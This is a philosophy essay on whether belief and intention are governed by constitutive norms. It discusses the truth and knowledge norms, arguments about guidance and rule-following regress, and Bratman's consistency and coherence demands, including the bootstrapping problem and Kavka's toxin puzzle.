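A more serious weakness of the permissive norm is that one can satisfy it by believing nothing. Carr points out in *Against the Truth Norm* that anyone who forms a belief risks breaking a norm against falsehoods, while someone who suspends judgement about everything runs no risk. If that were the only norm, the sensible policy would be total scepticism. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof also relied on the permissive norm's failure to require any belief when they argued that a permission can't explain transparency.

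Raleigh replies that a rule can be trivially easy for some people to follow and still bind others, as the commandment against coveting your neighbour's oxen does. He adds that a person who has excellent evidence but draws no conclusion from it makes at most a practical mistake. But if she considers the evidence and deliberately withholds belief, on his view she must think the evidence isn't good enough. That belief is false, so she has broken the norm.

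The sceptic's claim that our evidence is insufficient is false only if something makes that evidence good enough. If the only norm is to avoid falsehoods, the sceptic is right, because any evidence short of proof leaves a risk of error that we don't need to take. Raleigh therefore needs a further norm that favours believing things.

### Moving the "ought", or replacing it

Another way out is to give the "ought" wide scope:

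You ought to (believe p if and only if p is true).

This norm requires only that your beliefs and the facts match. It handles Ida's case well, since she can achieve a match by believing that it is raining and not believing the longer sentence. Bykvist and Hattiangadi object that no particular duty follows from it. Even when p is true, it doesn't follow that you ought to believe p, because there is another way to comply. Suppose I believe that the door is shut and it is open. I could give up the belief, but I could also get up and shut the door. A norm that counts both responses as equally good fails to distinguish belief from intention, since changing the world is the proper way to satisfy an intention, not a belief.

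Wei sees two options left for the normativist. One is to give up the principle that "ought" implies "can", which some philosophers reject for other reasons. A man who has gambled away the rent arguably still ought to pay it, even though he can't. The reply is less convincing for Ida, who did not cause her predicament and could not have avoided it by behaving better.

The other option is an evaluative norm, on which true beliefs are good or ideal. This avoids impossible demands because it makes no demands at all. But a normativist who adopts it gives up the claim that Ebenezer *ought* to believe that Mallory reached the summit only if Mallory did. The normativist could still say that being true is part of being a good belief, but an anti-normativist who explains belief by its biological function can say much the same.

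### In a position to know

Engel and some others replace truth with knowledge. Stated simply, their norm would be that you ought to believe p if and only if you know p. This never requires anyone to believe a blindspot, because nobody can know one. Unfortunately, it never requires anyone to do anything they aren't already doing, since people already believe whatever they know. Swindlehurst, in *The Knowledge Norm of Belief*, therefore defends a version that Hattiangadi had considered and rejected:

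If you consider whether p, you ought to believe p if you are in a position to know it, and ought not to believe it if you aren't.

Being in a position to know something means that you would know it if you believed it. Hattiangadi objected that someone might be in such a position, form the belief and still fail to know, and so end up in a poor state despite complying with the norm. Swindlehurst replies that this can't happen, because anyone who forms the belief without knowing wasn't in a position to know.

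The norm forbids Ida to believe the rain sentence, and it forbids false beliefs generally. But it requires an odd logic, which Swindlehurst illustrates with an example from Sven Rosenkranz. You are alone with a bougainvillea that has exactly seven blossoms. A storm is about to strip it, and you know that you don't care enough to count. You are in a position to know that there are seven blossoms, and in a position to know that nobody will ever know this, but you are not in a position to know both together. So we must give up the usual rule that someone in a position to know each of two things is in a position to know both together.

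Swindlehurst treats this as a logical drawback, but it is also a problem for the norm. If you consider both matters, you ought to believe that there are seven blossoms and you ought to believe that nobody will ever know it. Fulfilling the first duty makes the second belief false. The knowledge norm therefore handles the whole sentence but, much like Podlaskowski's proposal, still has trouble with its two halves.

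### Trying to comply

The strong norm also has a defence, which is to keep the demand for truth but limit it to matters on which a person has some attitude:

If you believe p, disbelieve p or suspend judgement about p, you ought to believe p if and only if p is true.

This restriction leaves out the truths that are too long and most of the trivial ones. It is better than Wedgwood's in one respect. Suppose a father keeps finding cigarette ends under his son's window but never lets himself wonder about them. Wedgwood's norm doesn't apply to him, because he hasn't considered whether his son smokes. But he does have an attitude on the matter, since he keeps assuring the neighbours that the boy has never touched a cigarette, so on the new version he ought to believe that his son smokes.

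True blindspots still fall under the norm if someone has an attitude to them. The defence depends on distinguishing what the norm requires from what a person should do in trying to meet it. Nobody can check directly whether her beliefs are true, so she has to go by evidence and consistency. Ida can see which policy to follow with the rain sentence:

| | The sentence is true | The sentence is false |
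|---|---|---|
| Ida believes it | impossible | she breaks the norm |
| Ida doesn't believe it | she breaks the norm | she meets the norm |

Someone trying to comply with the truth norm won't believe the sentence, because believing it is certain to violate the norm, while not believing it may satisfy the norm. A norm that demands the impossible is objectionable mainly because it leads people to attempt what they can't do, and this norm doesn't lead Ida to do that. The same reply applies when I don't know the answer to a quiz question. There is an answer I ought to believe, but given my evidence I should suspend judgement, and a norm on belief doesn't require me to look the answer up.

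Unlike the permissive norm, this defence explains why people should follow good evidence instead of playing safe. But it implies that Ida, in the lower left box, fails to do what she ought, even though she is not at fault and has no way of succeeding. This is tolerable if an "ought" sets a target, since a target can occasionally be unreachable. But if the "ought" is an instruction to Ida, she can fairly object that she cannot follow it.

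### Secretive and ungenerous

Carr argues that a normativist can't set aside sentences about unnoticed rain as isolated curiosities, and that the problem they raise would affect even a believer with an unlimited mind. She starts from the standard logic of "ought", on which something ought to be so if it is so in every ideal situation. What "you ought to believe all and only truths" requires therefore depends on which situations are ideal.

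Suppose there are eleven eggs in your fridge and you have no opinion about how many there are. If the ideal is to believe everything that is actually true, you ought to believe that there are eleven eggs. You also ought to believe that you don't believe this, since that is true too. But if you had both beliefs, the second would be false, so the norm requires a false belief.

Perhaps the ideal situations are instead those in which you are omniscient, whatever else is true in them. Then you ought to believe that you are omniscient, since you believe it in all of these situations. And since some of these situations contain no cats, it is not the case that you ought to believe that there are cats, even though there are plenty.

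The natural compromise, which is to choose the situation most like the actual one except that you are omniscient, still implies that you ought now to believe something false about yourself. In that situation you would know next week's lottery numbers and the cure for cancer. If the future goes on much as it actually will, you have kept all this to yourself, so you would truly believe that you are oddly secretive and ungenerous with your mother. If you behave as you normally would, you would truly believe that you are going to tell your mother the numbers. If the omniscience lasts only a moment, a version Carr also considers, you would truly believe that you are about to lose almost all your beliefs. Whether a person is generous depends partly on what she knows and keeps back, so we cannot cleanly separate beliefs about the world from beliefs about one's own mind.

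Norms against falsehood do better, but not perfectly. In an ideal situation you have no false beliefs, so you can't rightly believe that you have any. Most people have excellent evidence that some of their beliefs are false, but on this reading they are not allowed to believe this. Carr admits that this may not be a serious objection, since the belief is true only because you have broken the norm.

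Carr's argument is most damaging to its main target, theories that rank whole bodies of belief by their distance from an ideal one. A normativist about belief can say that the norm applies to beliefs one at a time. If there are eleven eggs and you don't believe it, you ought to believe that there are eleven eggs, and you ought to believe that you don't believe it, but it doesn't follow that you ought to believe both together. Carr considers this and replies that such a norm couldn't describe an ideal body of beliefs. That is true, but Boghossian and Shah were trying to say what makes a single state a belief, which doesn't obviously require an ideal.

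### The norm or its wording

Bykvist and Hattiangadi conclude that belief isn't constitutively normative. Carr concludes that there is no truth norm, though she still thinks that true beliefs are valuable and that people ought to respond rationally to their evidence. She compares the search for a wording of the norm to the search for a definition of knowledge, where repeated failure is some evidence that no simple definition exists.

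The failures are especially awkward for Boghossian. If Marco can't understand that Ebenezer believes something without grasping an "ought", it should be possible to say which "ought" he grasps. A normativist can answer that people follow rules of grammar that they can't state. This answer is fair because the verdicts in these cases are much clearer than the rules. Anyone who believes the rain sentence makes a mistake, and nobody is at fault for not counting blades of grass.

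"A belief is correct if and only if its content is true" easily delivers the first of these verdicts, and it demands nothing of anyone. The impossible demands appear only when somebody translates "correct" into an instruction. Anti-normativists can take this as a sign that the translation was a mistake, since the standard of accuracy for measurements still applies to towers that no surveyor could reach. But the evidence fits equally well with the translation merely being too strong. "You ought not to believe what is false" gives the right verdict on Ida and the farmer, and requires nothing that is impossible in principle. But stating a norm coherently doesn't show that it is in force, and Papineau could accept this wording and still see nothing wrong with a false belief about his lawn.

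The milder wording also creates a problem for the normativist. Boghossian hoped to derive the norms of evidence from the norm of truth. A ban on falsehoods can explain why people shouldn't believe things on poor evidence, but not why they should ever believe things on good evidence. The restricted strong norm can explain the latter, but only by giving Ida a duty she can't carry out.

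## Whether a norm that makes a thought what it is can guide it or be broken

Suppose the farmer ought not to believe that it is raining unless it is. He can comply with this norm, but it isn't obvious how he could use it. In *Against Content Normativity*, Glüer and Wikforss argue that nobody can use the truth norm to decide what to believe. They also reject the idea that following rules gives thoughts their content, arguing that a thinker could never begin to follow such rules and could never break them.

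### Too late to help

An investor who follows the advice to buy low and sell high first forms a view about the price. That view, together with her acceptance of the advice, then leads her to buy or sell. According to Glüer and Wikforss, rules generally guide people in this way, and the truth norm can't:

1. To follow a rule of the form "do X when C", a person must first form a belief about whether C holds.
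2. This belief and her acceptance of the rule must then lead her to do X.
3. The truth norm requires the farmer to believe that it is raining when it is raining.
4. So he must form a belief about whether it is raining before the norm can lead him to one.
5. By then he has already made up his mind, and from his point of view the norm only requires him to keep the belief he has.

*The Truth Norm and Guidance* (2010) compares the truth norm to an oracle whose only answer is that you should work it out for yourself.

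Steglich-Petersen had objected that this confuses what a norm requires with what someone must believe to apply it. The norm requires the farmer to believe that it is raining if it *is* raining, not if he already thinks so. An investor told to buy when the price is low also needs a belief about the price, but the advice is to buy when it is low, not when she thinks it is. Glüer and Wikforss accept the distinction and say that their argument never depended on ignoring it. They argue that the norm can't influence the farmer's belief, since he must have the belief before he can apply the norm.

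In *The No Guidance Argument*, Steglich-Petersen replies that this view of influence is too narrow. Suppose the farmer instead accepted a rule to believe only what it is pleasant to believe. He has hay lying in the field, so he would conclude that believing it is raining would spoil his afternoon, and would not form the belief. If he followed the truth norm, he would look out of the window, see the rain and believe that it is raining. So the rule he follows affects what he believes. Steglich-Petersen concedes that the truth norm does not help the farmer find out whether it is raining, and changes nothing once he has found out. It helps only with the earlier question of what sort of consideration matters.

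A few people do ask that question. A philosopher who wonders whether comfort can be a reason for belief might start to ignore comfort once she accepted the truth norm. But the farmer would look out of the window anyway, and Steglich-Petersen himself doubts that anyone could form a belief directly because it was pleasant. Glüer and Wikforss have since replied that his sense of "influence" is too wide to count as guidance by a norm, and they seem to be right about the farmer. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof add that if the norm doesn't explain why people who deliberate consider only the truth, the most plausible account of how it guides them fails as well. These objections matter little to Steglich-Petersen's argument, because he doesn't think belief is essentially normative and only wants to show that a person could be guided by the norm.

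Papineau accepts that the norm comes too late to guide anyone directly, but thinks it can guide people indirectly, through rules about how to avoid false beliefs. Someone who wants to avoid them has reason, for example, to consult experts or to consider the alternatives before making up her mind. She can tell whether she has consulted an expert without having settled the question she asked. Some of these rules are disputed. Doctors disagree about whether to suspend judgement on treatments untested in a randomised trial, and they could adopt either policy.

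Engel, who unlike Papineau is a normativist, also distinguishes a norm from the way people follow it. The truth norm defines what a correct belief is, and people follow it by following the evidence. Similarly, jurors ought to convict only the guilty, but they can't apply that rule directly, so they ask whether the prosecution has proved its case. The rule about guilt still seems to play a role, since it is the reason for having rules of proof.

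This seems to be the best reply to the guidance argument, and it keeps the truth norm as the standard behind the norms of evidence. But normativists then have to explain how the norms of evidence follow from the norm of truth, which Boghossian found hard to do. The reply also works just as well for Papineau, since anybody who wants to avoid error for moral or personal reasons will consult the same experts. So the fact that people follow evidence to get at the truth doesn't show that a norm of truth is part of what belief is.

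There is also evidence that people rarely reason their way to beliefs from norms of any kind. Wei's *Believing for truth and the model of epistemic guidance* (2022) cites experiments in which Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone made it harder for some participants to think carefully. These participants were much worse than the others at rejecting false statements, but almost as good at accepting true ones. This suggests that people tend to immediately believe what they are told or shown, and only sometimes check it afterwards. If so, norms may guide people in revising beliefs, but not in forming most of them.

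Wei admits that the evidence isn't conclusive and that it isn't much of a problem for Shah and Velleman, who never claimed that people apply the truth norm except when they deliberate. But Wei wants the norm to guide belief more widely, and so rejects the assumption that following a norm means reasoning from it. On Wei's account, the norm guides someone who believes something in response to its truth. She must be disposed to believe it when it is true and to give it up when it isn't, provided she is in a position to know. Lena, an optimist, correctly believes that her first novel is a great success, but the norm isn't guiding her, because she would have believed this even if the novel had flopped.

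This account distinguishes guidance from luck, and it fits how quickly people form most beliefs. But its conditions are so weak that Papineau's schmelievers may meet them too, since their states respond to the facts as ours do. Wei can say that the truth is also a reason for schmelievers to believe, whether or not they recognise it as one. Papineau would deny that it is always a reason, and the schmelievers' disposition to respond to the facts doesn't show whether Wei or Papineau is right.

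### The first thought

A person who follows the evidence has to judge what it supports. This judgement is itself a belief, so it ought to rest on evidence too. If she could form a belief properly only by applying a norm, each belief would require another one first, without end.

Glüer and Wikforss direct an argument of this kind at the claim that rules determine content:

1. A person's state has its content because she follows a certain rule.
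2. Following a rule is more than doing what it requires, since a person can do that by accident. She must be trying to do what it requires, or at least accept it.
3. Trying to do something, or accepting a rule, is a state with a content of its own.
4. So she must already be following another rule, which takes another state with content, and so on without end.

If having a thought requires following a rule, and following a rule requires a further state with content, nobody could have a first thought. Denying that following a rule requires such a state avoids this regress, but then it is hard to say how following a rule differs from behaving regularly. Stones fall in a regular way, and nobody thinks they are following a rule. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this worry in 1935 about rules of language that nobody ever explicitly adopted, warning that calling them rules might be no more than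 "an idle label". Glüer and Wikforss therefore speak of a dilemma of regress and idleness.

The dilemma doesn't affect normativists who claim only that a norm applies to a belief once it has its content. Boghossian doesn't need to say that following a rule makes Ebenezer's belief a belief about Everest. But he found a related regress that affects people who already have thoughts. Suppose I adopt the rule of answering any email that calls for an answer as soon as I receive it. The rule is general, so to apply it to this morning's email, I have to infer that I should answer this one. If inferring is itself a matter of following a rule, I have to apply the rule of inference to this case too, which takes another inference, and so on without end, so I never answer the email.

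Glüer and Wikforss reply that inferring isn't a matter of following rules. Alexander Miller suggests that I can apply the email rule "blindly", in Wittgenstein's phrase: my acceptance of the rule causes, in the right kind of way, my answering the email, without any inference in between. This explains the email case but not how a first thought is possible, because Miller still requires the person to accept the rule, and accepting a rule seems to be a state with content.

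Wieland argues in *Rules Regresses* that the problem is slightly more complicated than a dilemma, and normativists have looked for a position between the two horns. One proposal is that people must accept the rules that determine content but need not be guided by them every time. An ice hockey player who deliberately spears an opponent isn't following the ban on spearing, but the ban still applies to him because he has accepted the rules of the game.

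It follows from this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on meaning and content explains, that whenever a rule guides someone in forming a belief, she must also have some other state that a rule governs but didn't guide her in forming. This is hard to square with the view that forming a belief just is being guided by rules. The proposal also seems to leave the original problem in place. The hockey player can accept the rules of hockey because he could think before he ever played, but nobody could accept the rules for thinking before being able to think. The entry concludes that the view may work only if the rules are in force whatever thinkers' attitudes to them, as a country's laws are in force even for citizens who reject them.

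### Maps, mousetraps and parrots

Jarvis (2012), in *Norms of Intentionality*, defends a view of this kind. He agrees that we can't get our thoughts by intentionally following rules, but he compares beliefs to maps, and on this comparison the norms apply to the thoughts, not to the thinkers. He extends the comparison to plans. Joe bets that he can draw a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory, while José, a city planner, draws a plan for changing the city. By coincidence, the two sheets are identical down to the last molecule. Where they differ from the actual city, Joe's map is wrong and he loses his bet, but nothing is wrong with José's plan. One sheet is a map and the other a plan because of what each is for. Jarvis thinks beliefs differ from desires in the same way.

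Jarvis also thinks that having a purpose is a normative matter. Neither a plastic spoon nor a broken mousetrap will catch mice, but only the mousetrap is defective for that reason, because it is supposed to catch them. A mousetrap doesn't have to understand or accept anything to be subject to this standard, so there is no regress of rule-following. Jarvis thinks such standards can also help explain what things do. A drinks machine releases a can when you put money in partly because its builders took account of what such machines are supposed to do.

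The regress could still return. Joe's sheet is a map because he meant it to be one. If beliefs also got their purposes from somebody's intentions, there would have to be intentions before there were any thoughts. Jarvis answers that purposes don't always come from intentions. Hearts are for pumping blood, though nobody designed them. On one well-known theory, a thing has a purpose if it exists because of what it is able to do. Jarvis admits that this theory has counterexamples. After a large fall in share prices, frightened consumers may stop spending, which keeps prices down. Low prices then persist because of their effects, but nobody would say that the stock market is *for* keeping prices low.

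Even if a better theory of purposes deals with such cases, Jarvis's norms are much weaker than the ones Boghossian had in mind. Jarvis points out that a machine for torturing children would be working as it ought to when it tortured them, and that this would be no reason to approve of it.

It is also unclear whether "ought" adds anything to the facts about where a thing came from. Jarvis tests this by asking whether the "ought" can be paraphrased away. "If you want to harass the neighbours, you ought to play loud music" means little more than that loud music is a good way to harass them. But he thinks "this mousetrap ought to catch mice" has no such paraphrase, because it holds the mousetrap to a standard to which we don't hold the spoon. We do judge mousetraps this way, but a naturalist can explain that by the fact that someone made the mousetrap to catch mice and the spoon to eat with.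 So Jarvis avoids the regress, but whether his "ought" is idle depends on how much one expects an "ought" to add.

Hannah Ginsborg tries to give the norm a place in the thinker's mind without requiring the thinker to have thoughts already. Her account is about words. A builder's apprentice and a parrot can both learn to say "slab" when there is a slab in front of them. According to Ginsborg, the difference is that the apprentice takes what she says to be appropriate, in a sense that doesn't depend on her grasping a rule, a concept or a meaning. Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity. What the apprentice is disposed to apply the word to determines what it means, and her attitude that these uses are appropriate is why it means anything to her at all.

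If Ginsborg is right, there is no regress, because the attitude comes before any concepts, and the norm makes a difference, because the apprentice has the attitude and the parrot doesn't. Miller doubts that there is such an attitude. He argues that we can't make sense of someone taking a use to be appropriate unless she already takes the word to have a meaning, or to be subject to some standard. Ginsborg can reply that children often seem to have a sense of how a song or a game should go on well before they can state a rule for it. That seems true, but it is hard to tell whether they have no concept of the song or just can't put it into words.

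The other main objection concerns mistakes. Olivia Sultanescu argues that Ginsborg can't satisfy both of the demands that Kripke's sceptic makes. A person must have her own perspective on what she says, or else she is just making noises. But whether she is right must not depend on that perspective. Suppose a woman habitually forgets to carry and answers 115 when asked for 68 + 57. She is disposed to say 115 and to regard it as appropriate, so on Ginsborg's account it is hard to see why 115 isn't the right answer for what she means. Ginsborg might say that the woman would change her mind if she checked her work. But then Ginsborg has to say which of the woman's later reactions count, and Kripke had asked the same question about dispositions. To cover thoughts as well as words, the account also has to explain what the thinker does that she could find appropriate, since people don't produce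 concepts as they produce sounds.

### Breaking the rule

A rule that guides people can still fail to be a norm if nobody can disobey it. The argument from violation runs:

1. People can break a genuine norm.
2. If following a rule gives a thought its content, a person has that thought only if she follows the rule.
3. So if she breaks the rule, she doesn't have the thought.
4. So nobody can have the thought and break the rule, and the rule isn't a genuine norm.

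One rule is not to accept both that it was snowing and that it wasn't. If following this rule is part of what makes a thought the thought that it wasn't snowing, nobody could accept both, and anyone who seemed to would have to be thinking something else. But people do contradict themselves, especially about matters they haven't considered together.

The truth norm doesn't have this problem. If the farmer believes it is raining when the sky is clear, he breaks the norm, but his belief is still about rain. The argument also has less force against evaluative norms, since it can be good that something is so even if it couldn't have been otherwise. On Jarvis's view, a false belief is still a belief, just as a broken mousetrap is still a mousetrap. The argument threatens only the view that people's *following* rules determines what they think.

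A defender of that view can say that people need to follow the rules only most of the time. Papineau, who doesn't hold the view, notes that a chess player who cheats a little is still playing chess. Similarly, a person may contradict herself now and then and still be thinking "not". She can then break the rule on any particular occasion, though not on all of them, and that seems to be enough for it to be a norm. But this brings back the worry that the norm is idle. If she is thinking "not" because she mostly avoids contradictions, then what she mostly does gives her thought its content. It may also be true that she *ought* to avoid contradictions, but that seems to play no part in explaining the content.

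Hlobil's reply gives the "ought" a larger role. He says that a thought is the thought it is because the thinker is open to assessment by certain norms, whether or not she obeys them. Laws work like this. A driver who does ninety in a fifty zone has broken the law, whether or not he accepts the limit or has noticed the sign, and the law would still apply to him if he broke it every day. On this view, a thinker can break the norms of thought as often as she likes. Nobody has to follow or accept them for them to be in force, so the regress doesn't start either.

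Hlobil's position is the most promising reply for someone who thinks that norms determine content, but it makes it harder to say why particular norms apply to a particular person. This is easy to explain for laws. A driver who takes the ferry from France to England has to drive on the left when he arrives, because he is in England and Parliament makes the laws there. Norms of thought have no such legislature. If the norms that apply to a thinker depend on her own habits, then her habits seem to determine her thoughts, and the norms again seem to play no role. If they depend on her community, as on Brandom's account, we need to know how its members come to be bound by norms. If they depend on biological functions, they are of Jarvis's modest kind.

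Hlobil could refuse to choose and say it is simply a fact that Kripke's woman ought to answer 125. Kripke's sceptic would then ask why the rule for plus binds her, and not the rule for quus, when everything she has ever done fits both.

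## Whether intentions have constitutive norms

Intentions can go wrong too, though not usually in the way beliefs do. In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose the list includes butter and the man comes home with margarine. If the detective has written "butter", he can correct his mistake by changing the word to "margarine", but the man can't correct his own mistake by making the same change to his shopping list. Anscombe calls the man's mistake one of performance, not of judgement.

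The record resembles a belief and the list resembles an intention. When a belief doesn't match the world, the mistake is in the belief, but when a man intends one thing and, without changing his mind, does another, the mistake is in his action. It doesn't follow that he *ought* to have done what he intended. A poisoner who absent-mindedly puts sugar in his rival's tea instead of arsenic has made a mistake of performance, but only by the standard of his own plan, and nobody thinks he ought to have used the arsenic. Moreover, Anscombe's standard applies to what people do, whereas the truth norm applies to the belief itself. A norm on intention would have to concern which intentions people ought to have.

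### What a plan requires

The best-known proposals of this kind come from Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future when they could leave every decision until the last moment. His answer, summarised in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, is that thinking takes time and that people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. An intention settles a matter, so people can stop thinking about it and plan around it. A desire doesn't do this. I may want to spend Saturday by the sea and also want to spend it in the library, and neither desire settles where I will be.

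Bratman thinks plans can do this job only if they meet two demands. One is consistency:

You ought not to (intend A, intend B, and believe that you can't do both).

The other is means-end coherence:

You ought not to (intend E, believe that you must now intend M to achieve E, and not intend M).

His own example is a trip home to San Francisco. He intends to fly on Sunday evening and hasn't yet decided how to get from his hotel to the airport.

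1. Earlier in the week there is nothing wrong with this gap, because he doesn't yet need to fill it.
2. By Sunday he believes that he will miss the flight unless he settles on a way of getting to the airport. If he still intends to fly but has settled on nothing, he is means-end incoherent.
3. He could take the afternoon limousine. But he also intends to meet an old friend that afternoon and can't do both, so adding the limousine to his plans would make them inconsistent.
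4. A taxi or a bus after the meeting would be consistent with everything else. The demands don't favour either, so he weighs speed and convenience against cost and decides on a taxi at six.
5. When he sees that it is six, he normally takes the taxi without thinking about it again.

Consistency by itself rules out very little. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues 2020) gives a formal version, in which an agent's intentions are coherent if the agent believes it possible to carry them all out. In one example, a household robot has enough money for food or cleaning equipment, but not both. Its intention to buy both may still count as coherent if it could rob a bank between the two purchases.

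Intentions also have to be fairly stable. Bratman imagines that he has decided to go to the theatre rather than a piano concert, and finds on arriving that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he reconsidered, he might reasonably choose the concert. But reconsidering would take time and might upset other plans, so it can be reasonable to go to the play anyway. People rarely work out whether to reopen a decision. They rely on habits, which Bratman considers reasonable if they help people satisfy their rational desires well enough in the long run.

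A normativist needs the demands on intention to be norms and to be part of what intending is. Bratman writes that we can understand what an intention is through a network of "regularities and norms", which sounds like normativism, but he argues for the two claims separately. He calls resistance to reconsideration a defining feature of intention. This is plausible, since someone who reopened every decision whenever a price changed would never have decided anything, but the resistance is a regularity in how people behave rather than a norm. He argues that people ought to be consistent and coherent because of the benefits. That makes these demands instrumental norms, like the advice to take an umbrella if you want to stay dry. Someone could accept them without thinking that they help make a state an intention.

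### Two targets and ten copies

Bratman devised a case that tests the demand for consistency. Suppose you are playing two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to guide a missile into a target in each. The games are linked so that both shut down if both missiles are about to hit, which makes it impossible to hit both targets. You know this, but you think your best chance of hitting one target is to go for both. You hit the one on the left.

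You hit the left-hand target intentionally, since you were trying to and it was no fluke. According to what Bratman calls the Simple View, you do something intentionally only if you intend to do it. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* illustrates the view's appeal with a more ordinary case. If I start my car intentionally, I surely intend to do something, and starting the car seems to be what I intend. On this view, then, you intended to hit the left-hand target. You were trying just as hard to hit the right-hand one, so you must have intended that as well. But you believed that you couldn't hit both, so you violated the demand for consistency, although you did nothing irrational.

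Bratman keeps the demand for consistency and gives up the Simple View. He says you intended only to *try* for each target, and you could carry out both intentions. Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies states that all look like intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains the alternative, on which you did intend to hit both, and the demand can be outweighed when there is a good reason to pursue incompatible things. Others suggest that you partly intended each, as people may partly believe something. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, rewords the norm so that such cases no longer count against it.

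If Bratman is right, your attitude to the left-hand target guided your hand and led you to choose means, but it was not an intention, because it was not subject to the demand for consistency. A critic may suspect that he is protecting the demand by refusing to call anything that breaks it an intention. But he has identified a real kind of state, one that people can rely on in further planning. Someone can sensibly apply for two full-time jobs that both start on Monday, but she can't sensibly sign both contracts. Once she has signed one, she can look for a flat near the office, whereas an application gives her nothing to plan around. States that people rely on in this way would naturally be consistent, but their use in planning may explain this without any norm.

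In Davidson's example, a man presses hard on his pen, hoping to make ten carbon copies at once, but he doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the last sheet. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally, and he seems to intend to make ten. He doesn't violate the demand for consistency, because he doesn't believe that ten copies are impossible. But the example suggests that people can intend to do something without believing that they will do it, which is a problem for the view that the norms on intention come from norms on belief.

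### Leo's wetsuit

Suppose Leo decides, on a whim, to swim across the harbour in January. He knows he needs a wetsuit, which costs £200. On a narrow reading, the demand for means-end coherence would be:

If you intend E and believe that you must intend M to achieve it, you ought to intend M.

Leo satisfies the condition, so he ought to buy a wetsuit. But he had no reason to buy one before his whim, and swimming across the harbour is still a terrible idea. He seems to have created a reason out of nothing. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem, after the impossible feat of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps.

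Bratman has a further objection to the idea that intentions are reasons for taking the means. A reason is one consideration among others, so if Leo's intention to swim were a reason to get a wetsuit, he could weigh it against the price and decide that £200 is too much. But if he decides not to get a wetsuit while still believing he needs one and still intending to swim, he is muddled, however good his reasons for saving the money. The demand for coherence is strict, so it can't be outweighed as a reason can.

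John Broome (2001) argues in *Are Intentions Reasons* that intending an end requires a person to intend the means, but gives him no reason to take them if the end isn't worth pursuing. The requirement therefore has wide scope, as in the formula for means-end coherence given earlier, which Bratman came to accept. Leo can comply by buying the wetsuit or by abandoning the swim, and he should abandon the swim. Broome also thinks that a person must act on an intention unless he deliberately gives it up, so Leo can't let the plan lapse through neglect.

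On the wide-scope reading, Leo has a third way out: he can persuade himself that he doesn't need a wetsuit. Broome can reply that norms on belief exclude this, because it goes against the evidence about cold water. The case is harder if Leo is so obsessed that he can't abandon the swim. Kieran Setiya has used such cases to argue that bootstrapping returns. If Leo ought either to drop the end or to intend the means, and can't drop the end, it seems that he ought to buy the wetsuit. Someone who accepts Broome's answer has to deny that "ought" works like this, which is not unreasonable, since a burglar who can't stop burgling doesn't thereby acquire a duty to buy a crowbar.

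Some philosophers accept that intentions provide reasons. Mintoff, in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes David Gauthier's view that people's lives sometimes go better if they can commit themselves to an action, even one they expect to be worse than the alternatives when the time comes. On this view, people should stick to such commitments as long as they expect to be better off than if they had made none. This doesn't help Leo, whose commitment to the swim makes his life worse from the start.

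Niko Kolodny doubts that there is any reason to be coherent as such. If Leo has good enough reason to swim, he has good enough reason to get what he needs for it. If he doesn't, he shouldn't intend to swim. On Kolodny's view, Leo's mistake in either case is a failure to respond to the reasons for and against swimming, and it adds nothing to say that his attitudes don't fit together. Incoherence is a sign that something has gone wrong, just as a contradiction between two witnesses shows that one of them is wrong, but witnesses have no special duty to avoid contradicting each other.

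Kolodny's argument is weakest when there is enough reason for either of two options. Suppose Anna could equally well spend her holiday in Lisbon or at home. She intends to go to Lisbon, believes that she must book by Friday, and doesn't intend to book. There is nothing wrong with intending to go, or with not intending to book, so the reasons for each attitude don't explain what is wrong with having both. Kolodny could point out that she may waste time reading guidebooks, or end up with no holiday plans. But if none of this happens, and she stays at home and enjoys herself, it is not obvious that anything is wrong beyond her being in a muddle.

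Bratman's appeal to long-run benefits has a related problem, since a good planner's habits don't help every time. Suppose Anna's general habit of booking what she intends to book is good, but booking would do her no good this time. If the value of the habit gives her a reason to book anyway, her intention has in effect provided the reason, and the bootstrapping problem returns. If it doesn't, the theory seems to recommend a habit that sometimes leads her to act irrationally. In later work Bratman added that consistent and coherent plans are part of governing one's own life, which has value in itself. A reviewer of this work, in Metapsychology's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, agreed with most of what Bratman wrote about self-governance but couldn't see why the practical benefits of coherence were not enough. Those benefits may be enough to show that coherence is usually worth having,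 but they can't show that every incoherent person is doing something wrong. A norm that makes intentions what they are would presumably have to apply to every intention.

### The toxin

Consistency and coherence concern how intentions fit together, but the truth norm applies to beliefs one at a time. In 2008 Nishi Shah proposed a closer parallel to the truth norm for intention. He argued that the question whether to intend to do something gives way to the question whether to do it, just as the question whether to believe something gives way to the question whether it is true. Someone wondering whether to intend to move to Leeds will think about jobs and rents in Leeds, not about the merits of having the intention. Shah concluded that the reasons for intending to do something must be reasons for doing it.

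*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes the natural test case. A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will receive a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether you have this intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and you may change your mind after you receive it.

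The money is harder to earn than it looks, because you can't intend to drink the toxin while planning to change your mind in the morning. By then, drinking will make you ill without affecting whether you get the money. You already know that you will have no reason to drink, so it seems that you can't intend to. Kavka rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman who will kill you if you don't drink. He concludes that people can't intend whatever they want, because their reasons for action limit their intentions, as their evidence limits their beliefs.

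This fits Shah's view very well, since the million dollars is a reason to intend to drink but not a reason to drink. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, describes cases that fit it less well. Someone may decide now between two equally good options because deciding will let her stop worrying and get on with urgent work. Another person may form an intention to help a neighbour next month because the neighbour will help him now only if he has that intention. In both cases the benefit comes from intending, not from the intended action. Shah could reply that these people also have reasons for the actions themselves, but their reasons for intending would still include more than reasons for the action, so his principle would need to be weaker.

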